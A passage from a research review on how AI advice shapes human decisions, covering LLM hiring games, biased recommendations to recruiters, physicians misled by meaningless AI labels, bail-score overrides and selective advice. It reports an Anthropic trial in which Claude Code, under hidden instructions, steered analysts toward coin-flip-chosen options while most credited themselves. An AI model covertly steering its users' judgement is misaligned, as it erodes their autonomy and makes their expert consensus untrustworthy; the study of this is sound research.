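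Early commitment can lead to worse results when one option really is better. In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026), models had 50 rounds to delegate work to either of two partners, one better than the other. The models usually settled on one partner within the first few rounds and kept to it, and in many runs it was the worse one. An algorithm that favours uncertain options, like the exploring algorithm for hiring, tried both partners and then mostly used the better one.

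Raising the temperature made little difference in the hiring game, and asking models to be fair helped only sometimes. The most effective remedy was a bonus for variety. The first hire from a group into a type of job earned an extra point, the second earned half a point, the third earned a third of a point, and so on. With this bonus, nearly all the models spread the groups across jobs more evenly than random choice would. The incentive was strong, because a successful hire itself earned only one point. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that such a bonus could reduce the number of successful hires if the groups differed in relevant ways, such as education.

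Sharing information makes hiring more uneven. *Collective Bias Emerges Even from Rational Social Learning* (Gao and Bai, 2025) describes an experiment in which ten managers each hired repeatedly from ten equally able groups. When GPT-4o played managers who saw only their own results, each group received between 5% and 15% of the hires. When the managers saw everyone's results, about 80% of the hires went to a single group. In a shorter version with 2,000 people, sharing results also led managers to concentrate their hiring on a few groups.

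The same thing happened with simple statistical programs that had never read any human text. They updated their estimates correctly after every hire, yet when they shared results, more than half the hires went to a few groups while others received less than 1%. This is the clearest evidence that such a bias can arise without being inherited. When one group really was more productive, sharing helped because the managers found that group sooner. It raised successful hires by 2% for the statistical programs, 5% for GPT-4o and 17% for people.

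Training on human choices might even reduce this particular bias. In the test of exploration, Centaur tried uncertain options about as readily as people did, which Binz and colleagues say many language models fail to do. If that carried over to hiring, a model trained to copy people would sort equal groups less rigidly than the chatbots did. It would still sort them more than random choice would, because people sort them too.

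## Randomised experiments on people who receive recommendations

Organisations often use a model to advise a judge, doctor or recruiter, who makes the final choice. The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of this kind in high-risk areas such as healthcare. The benefit of a good model then depends on how people respond to its advice. They may ignore it, follow it when it is wrong, or override it when it is right.

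Suppose an official decides 100 yes-or-no cases and gets 70 right, while a model gets 80 right. Both are right in 60 cases, only the model is right in 20, only the official is right in 10, and both are wrong in the remaining 10. The model's advice can change the result only in the 30 cases where they disagree.

| What the official does when the model disagrees | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| Always keeps her own answer | 70 |
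| Always follows the model | 80 |
| Follows the model half the time, at random | 75 |
| Follows the model only when it is right | 90 |
| Follows the model only when it is wrong | 60 |

If she follows the model in a share *f* of the 20 cases where only it is right, and a share *g* of the 10 cases where only she is right, her number of correct decisions is

60 + 20*f* + 10(1 − *g*)

If she accepts half of the model's bad advice, she has to accept at least three quarters of its good advice to do as well as the model would alone.

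A more accurate model can even leave her with less to gain. Suppose a second model gets 85 cases right but makes nearly the same mistakes as the official, so that she is right and it is wrong in only two cases. Even if she always knew when to follow it, she would get 87 right, compared with 90 with the less accurate model. A decision-trained model is likely to resemble the second one, because it repeats the mistakes that staff share. Its advice may also be unusually persuasive, since *(De)Noise* (Grgić-Hlača, Ali and colleagues, 2024) cites evidence that people more readily accept advice from a model whose errors resemble human ones.

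*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled the results of 106 experiments. On average, people with AI help did better than people alone, but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI.

### Help from other people's judgements

*(De)Noise* comes closest to testing whether a model of human judgements can make its users more accurate and more consistent. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues asked 643 people in the United States to estimate the asking prices of 30 apartments on Manhattan's Upper West Side from eight facts about each, such as its floor area and monthly fees. Participants had first practised on ten other apartments, whose prices they learned afterwards. After estimating the 30 prices, they reviewed their estimates in one of five randomly assigned ways.

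| How people reviewed their estimates | Estimates changed | Fall in average error | Fall in average distance from the group's mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| One at a time, without help | 29% | $7,600 | $2,300 |
| One at a time, with a model's price estimate | 67% | $104,900 | $122,200 |
| In random pairs, without help | 29% | $400 | −$7,800 |
| In pairs they had ranked differently from most people | 39% | $33,100 | $26,500 |
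| In the same kind of pairs, with the majority's ranking stated | 43% | $28,100 | $26,300 |

People who reviewed their estimates without help did not clearly improve. People improved most with help from the model that estimated prices, a linear regression trained on the asking prices of other apartments. Its own estimates were wrong by $143,200 on average.

The pairs in the last two rows came from a decision-trained model that was given no prices. The researchers trained it on the answers of 800 other people, who were asked which of two apartments cost more. Twenty people judged each of 1,000 pairs, and the researchers gave more weight to those who felt confident. The model predicted the majority's answer 98.4% of the time. It also picked the apartment with the higher asking price in 88.5% of pairs, because the majority was usually right.

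For example, if a participant valued apartment A at $600,000 and apartment B at $900,000, but the model predicted that most people would consider A more expensive, the program would show her both apartments again and let her change either price. Telling participants what the majority thought made no significant difference, perhaps because they could guess it. Showing them random pairs did not help, so the benefit came from directing their attention to estimates that were probably wrong.

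An aid built entirely from human judgements can therefore reduce its users' errors as well as their disagreements. The price model reduced error about three times as much, but it also gave participants a figure for every apartment, whereas the other aid gave no figures and let them revisit only about 17 of the 30. The comparison therefore does not show how much better it is to train on prices than on judgements. A better test would show one group the predicted price and another the average of other people's estimates.

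Unlike the first aid, the second can miss errors that most participants share. Participants initially tended to set their prices too low. If everyone undervalued every apartment by 20%, all their rankings would be correct and the program would have nothing to query. If most people ranked two apartments wrongly, it would prompt the few who ranked them correctly to reconsider. The researchers reduced this risk by choosing the pairs for which the model was most confident, since it was more often right about those. They also warn that such an aid could suppress minority views, and advise against using it where differences between people are valuable.

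Advice does not always make people more consistent. In a pilot study, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues gave participants criminal risk predictions that were right only 58% of the time. Participants agreed more on some cases after seeing the advice. On others they agreed less, mainly because some who had been right changed their answers. Even good advice may help professionals less than it helped the participants asked about New York property, most of whom probably knew little about it.

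### Advice that contains an error

Glickman and Sharot followed a bias from people to a model and then to other people, in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (2024). Participants briefly saw sets of faces and said whether each set looked more sad or more happy on average. Half the sets were sadder, but the first group answered "more sad" about 53% of the time. A neural network trained on their answers chose "more sad" about 65% of the time, as expected if a model favours the most common answer.

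New participants then gave their own answers, saw the network's, and could change theirs. When the network disagreed with them, they did so about a third of the time. Their share of "more sad" answers rose from about 50% before they worked with the network to about 56% while they worked with it, and this share grew over time. Participants who saw answers from people instead changed their own in only about a tenth of disagreements and did not become more biased.

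The task was artificial and participants had little reason to resist, so a shift of six percentage points may not be typical of work that matters to people. But the experiment covers the whole sequence, from a small human bias to a larger one in the model to a new bias in its users. The influence can also be beneficial, since people in a related experiment who worked with an accurate algorithm became more accurate themselves.

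People may keep making an algorithm's error after they stop receiving its advice. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (Vicente and Matute, 2023) reports three experiments in which participants classified images of tissue for a simulated medical diagnosis. Some had help from an AI that was consistently wrong about one kind of image, although they could have found the right answer by looking at the cells. They made the AI's mistake more often than participants who worked alone, and they kept making it after the researchers took the AI away.

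People who have used a model for a long time may still make its errors when they decide without it. A developer who switches the model off for a month to collect new training data from them would therefore not necessarily get independent human judgements.

Wilson, Sim and colleagues studied racially biased advice. Their 528 participants completed 1,526 hiring exercises for 16 jobs. Each exercise gave them four minutes to read a job description and five résumés and choose three men to interview. The researchers had checked that the work histories they compared were about equally good. They used names and membership of student or cultural groups to suggest whether a candidate was white, Black, Hispanic or Asian.

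Each participant did one exercise without recommendations, one with recommendations that treated the groups equally, and two with biased recommendations. In the moderately biased version, the simulated AI favoured one group about as often as real language models had in the researchers' tests. For example, when the choice was between white and Black candidates, about 83% of its recommendations favoured white men. In the severe version, it recommended only white candidates for well-paid jobs and only candidates from the other group for low-paid ones. Some participants saw these patterns reversed.

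Without advice, or with unbiased advice, people chose white and non-white candidates at similar rates. With biased AI advice, they chose the group it recommended up to 90% of the time. They followed the advice whichever group it favoured, even when it contradicted common stereotypes about race and status. The bias in their choices therefore came from the advice. Even people who considered the recommendations poor or unimportant could still be influenced by them in some conditions.

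Some participants first took a test of how quickly they associated racial groups with high or low status. Taking it increased the selection of candidates who did not fit the stereotype by up to 13%, but it did not cancel the effect of the advice. A reminder about bias may therefore help somewhat.

The 90% figure is an upper limit, and the candidates were about equally qualified, so participants could easily follow the AI without choosing someone worse. Recruiters might resist more if the advice meant rejecting a clearly better candidate. But many real shortlists contain several candidates whom a recruiter can hardly tell apart, and there a slight bias in the advice could decide who gets an interview.

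In both studies the researchers built the errors into the advice, so the results measure how strongly advice influences people but do not test whether a model would learn those errors from human decisions.

### Physicians who could see the results

*Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested whether 223 physicians recruited online would notice that an AI was wrong when they could see what happened to their patients. Each physician treated 60 imaginary patients with an invented disease. An AI had supposedly classified half of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as having low sensitivity. The labels were meaningless, because the drug was no more effective in one group than in the other.

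For each patient, the physician decided whether to give the drug and immediately learned whether the patient recovered. At the end, she rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100. In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, so the correct rating was 50. In the second, 70% recovered with or without it, so the correct rating was 0.

| | Labelled highly sensitive | Labelled less sensitive |
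|---|---|---|
| Useful drug (105 physicians): share of patients treated | 89% | 56% |
| Useful drug: average rating (correct answer 50) | 69.5 | 51.0 |
| Useless drug (118 physicians): share of patients treated | 78% | 37% |
| Useless drug: average rating (correct answer 0) | 67.6 | 47.2 |

The labels had a large effect on treatment and beliefs. The differences in treatment were 0.91 and 0.95 standard deviations of the variation between physicians, and the differences in ratings were about 0.7. With the useful drug, the less sensitive group received a fair rating but too little treatment. At these rates, about five more of its 30 patients would have recovered if physicians had treated them as often as the other group.

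The physicians' own decisions partly explain why they did not discover the mistake. They treated more of the patients labelled highly sensitive, so more of those patients recovered, about 19 out of 30 against 14 in the other group. Anyone who only counted recoveries would have concluded that the labels were right. Physicians needed to compare treated and untreated patients with the same label, but the average physician left untreated only about three of those labelled highly sensitive. The physicians had produced evidence that seemed to confirm their initial belief, as had the players in the hiring game who kept choosing the group that had succeeded first.

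This explanation works less well for the useless drug, because in that case recoveries were equally common in both groups. Vinas and colleagues point to research showing that people tend to credit a treatment when they use it often and patients often recover. But neither experiment included physicians who saw no labels, so it is unclear how much of the general overrating of the useless drug was due to AI.

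It was also reasonable for the physicians to give the labels some weight. They knew nothing about the disease or the drug, and their training encourages them to follow established classifications unless they have a strong reason not to. The experimenters did not tell them whether anyone had tested the system. A doctor treating a familiar illness would know more about the patients and might be quicker to doubt a wrong label. The first experiment found no sign that physicians who viewed AI more favourably, or had more confidence in this system, followed the labels more closely. A hospital therefore could not rely on an attitude questionnaire to find the staff most at risk of following wrong labels.

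### Analysts and their agents

*Who's Aligned to Whom?*, by Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin, reports a trial at the AI company Anthropic of how advice affects professional choices that have no single right answer. Fifty analysts who specialised in estimating cause and effect spent about an hour working with Claude Code, the company's programming agent. They had to judge whether an advisory programme for farmers in a fictional cooperative had worked, and whether the cooperative should expand or end it.

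*AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) lists the four choices Turner faced in the study, each between two defensible options. Turner could measure yield per hectare or per dollar of operating costs, and compare farms using either of two statistical methods. The study could include every member of the cooperative or only the farms that had enrolled, and could count each farm equally or in proportion to its output.

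For each choice, and for the final recommendation, the researchers flipped a coin to decide which option the agent would favour, without telling the analysts. According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), the agent had hidden instructions to argue for its side honestly, without falsifying data, and to change its position if the data clearly contradicted it.

The analysts chose the option the agent favoured 86% of the time. A coin flip determined which option that was, so they would have matched it 50% of the time if the agent had had no influence. Switching the agent's support from one option to the other raised the share of analysts choosing the newly favoured option by 72 percentage points. The agent also often persuaded analysts to abandon a position they had already taken, with an estimated effect of 53 points.

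Its direct effect on the final recommendation was smaller, at 17 points, and could have been due to chance. But the earlier choices had already shaped the results. In an exploratory analysis, the agent's preferences on those four choices alone predicted 82% of the final recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation.

Afterwards, more than half the analysts said the recommendation was more their own than the agent's. When they explained their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, but only 15% mentioned the agent. The Transmitter describes a similar result in an older experiment on property prices. False asking prices influenced estate agents with an average of seven to nine years' experience as much as they influenced students, but most of the estate agents, unlike the students, did not admit it. Asking staff how much they relied on a recommendation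 is therefore a poor way to measure its influence.

The agent may have persuaded the analysts with good arguments, or they may simply have gone along with it. Either way, the trial does not show that their decisions became worse, because neither option was wrong. It also does not show a model passing on a human error, because a coin flip determined the agent's preference. The sample was small, and the researchers registered their analysis plan only after 17 participants had started.

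The findings suggest that agreement between professionals may become a less useful sign of quality. If all the analysts had used an agent with the same preference, and each had followed it 86% of the time independently, any two of them would have made the same choice about 76% of the time. A manager might take this for professional consensus, although the analysts would have agreed just as often on the opposite choice if the coin had landed the other way. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) observes that people usually assume experts who hand work to an agent still make the important decisions, and this trial gives good reason to check that assumption.

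Professionals do better when they can verify the advice. In a randomised trial at Microsoft (Bono, 2025), security analysts examined emails that users had reported as suspicious. Analysts with an AI agent found up to 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute as those working alone, and their verdicts were 77% more accurate. They spent 53% more time on malicious emails and did not automatically accept the agent's verdict that an email was malicious. Microsoft, like Anthropic, was testing its own product, but the difference in results makes sense because an analyst can look for evidence that an email is fraudulent, whereas checking could not show that yield per hectare was the right measure.

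### Officials who can override a score

The estimated gains from the New York bail models do not account for judges overriding the models, but other studies have examined what officials do when they see a score.

The most direct evidence comes from Dane County, Wisconsin, where researchers randomly chose which bail cases came with a risk assessment based on a few facts about the defendant's age, charge and record. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) found that the assessment did not clearly improve the accuracy of judges' decisions to require cash bail. Following the assessment alone would generally have made those decisions less accurate. These findings are compatible with the New York results, because a simple points system may be less useful than a model that combines many facts, and the Wisconsin judges may have made better decisions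 than those in New York.

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied overrides. They used the near-random assignment of cases to bail judges, rather than a randomised trial, to deal with selective labels. When judges overrode the algorithm's recommendation, 90% of them did worse than the algorithm, and most did no better than if they had chosen cases to override at random. The other 10% did better than the algorithm. They appeared to make more use of relevant private information and to react less to striking but uninformative facts. A court that banned all overrides would probably gain accuracy overall but lose the contribution of its best judges.

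An override can also reflect a different goal. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024) examined Virginia's introduction of risk scores for sentencing. Judges gave longer sentences to people with high scores and shorter ones to people with low scores, but the study found no robust evidence that reoffending fell. One reason was that judges remained lenient towards young defendants, who are more likely to reoffend. Many judges consider young people less to blame for their crimes, so this leniency was not necessarily an error of judgement, even though it reduced the scores' effect on crime.

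Child-welfare staff in Allegheny County gave a more encouraging example of human oversight. A fault in the hotline's software caused it to show some of them wrong risk scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the scores staff saw with those the software should have shown. Staff were less likely to follow a recommendation when the score was wrong, even where they needed a supervisor's approval to override it. They did not know about the fault, but they had the caller's account and could look up the family's history themselves.

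The physicians in the drug experiments had no such independent information about a patient, which may be why they did much worse at spotting wrong labels. But the hotline's faulty scores conflicted with what staff could see, whereas a score that reproduced the staff's own shared misconception would look reasonable to them. The study therefore supports human oversight as a defence against technical faults, but provides little evidence about its value against errors that a model has learned from the same staff.

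### Giving advice only where it helps

If advice helps with some decisions and harms others, a developer can try to show it only for the decisions it helps. Suppose a hospital has equal numbers of two kinds of case. Doctors working alone judge 90% of the first kind correctly and 60% of the second, while a model judges 80% of both correctly. When doctors see the model's advice, they accept some of it, and their accuracy falls to 85% on the first kind and rises to 72% on the second.

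| Policy | First kind | Second kind | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors decide without advice | 90% | 60% | 75% |
| Doctors always receive advice | 85% | 72% | 78.5% |
| The model decides everything | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Doctors receive advice only on the second kind | 90% | 72% | 81% |

Selective advice does best here, although the model and its recommendations are the same throughout. Letting the model decide the second kind on its own would raise overall accuracy further, to 85%. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) reached a similar conclusion in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, an experiment with professional radiologists. Seeing an AI's predictions did not improve the radiologists' diagnoses on average. It helped when the AI was confident and did harm when the AI was unsure, partly because radiologists did not combine the predictions correctly with their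 own judgement. The researchers concluded that it would usually be better to give each case either to a radiologist or to the AI.

Where the law or common sense requires a person to decide, a system can still limit its advice to certain cases. In *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity*, McLaughlin and Spiess (2024) treat "no recommendation" as one of the system's options. They model what a person would do without advice and how a recommendation would change that decision, and the system recommends something only where the change should be an improvement. Noti and Chen (2022) tested a system of this kind in *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, with online participants who assessed defendants' risk. Those who received advice only when the system predicted it would help made better decisions than those who always received it.

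Whether to use computer assistance can also depend on the person. When 50 professionals read mammograms with and without it, according to The Transmitter, the six most skilled detected significantly fewer of the difficult cancers with the computer's help. A clinic could switch the assistance off for its most skilled readers and keep it for colleagues who benefit, but it would want to confirm the result first, because it comes from only six people.

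Past decisions alone are not enough to design selective advice, because the developer has to know how accurate people are with and without advice on each kind of case. This usually requires recording outcomes and randomly withholding advice for a while. Users who notice that the system gives advice only when they are likely to be wrong may also take less care over cases where it gives none.
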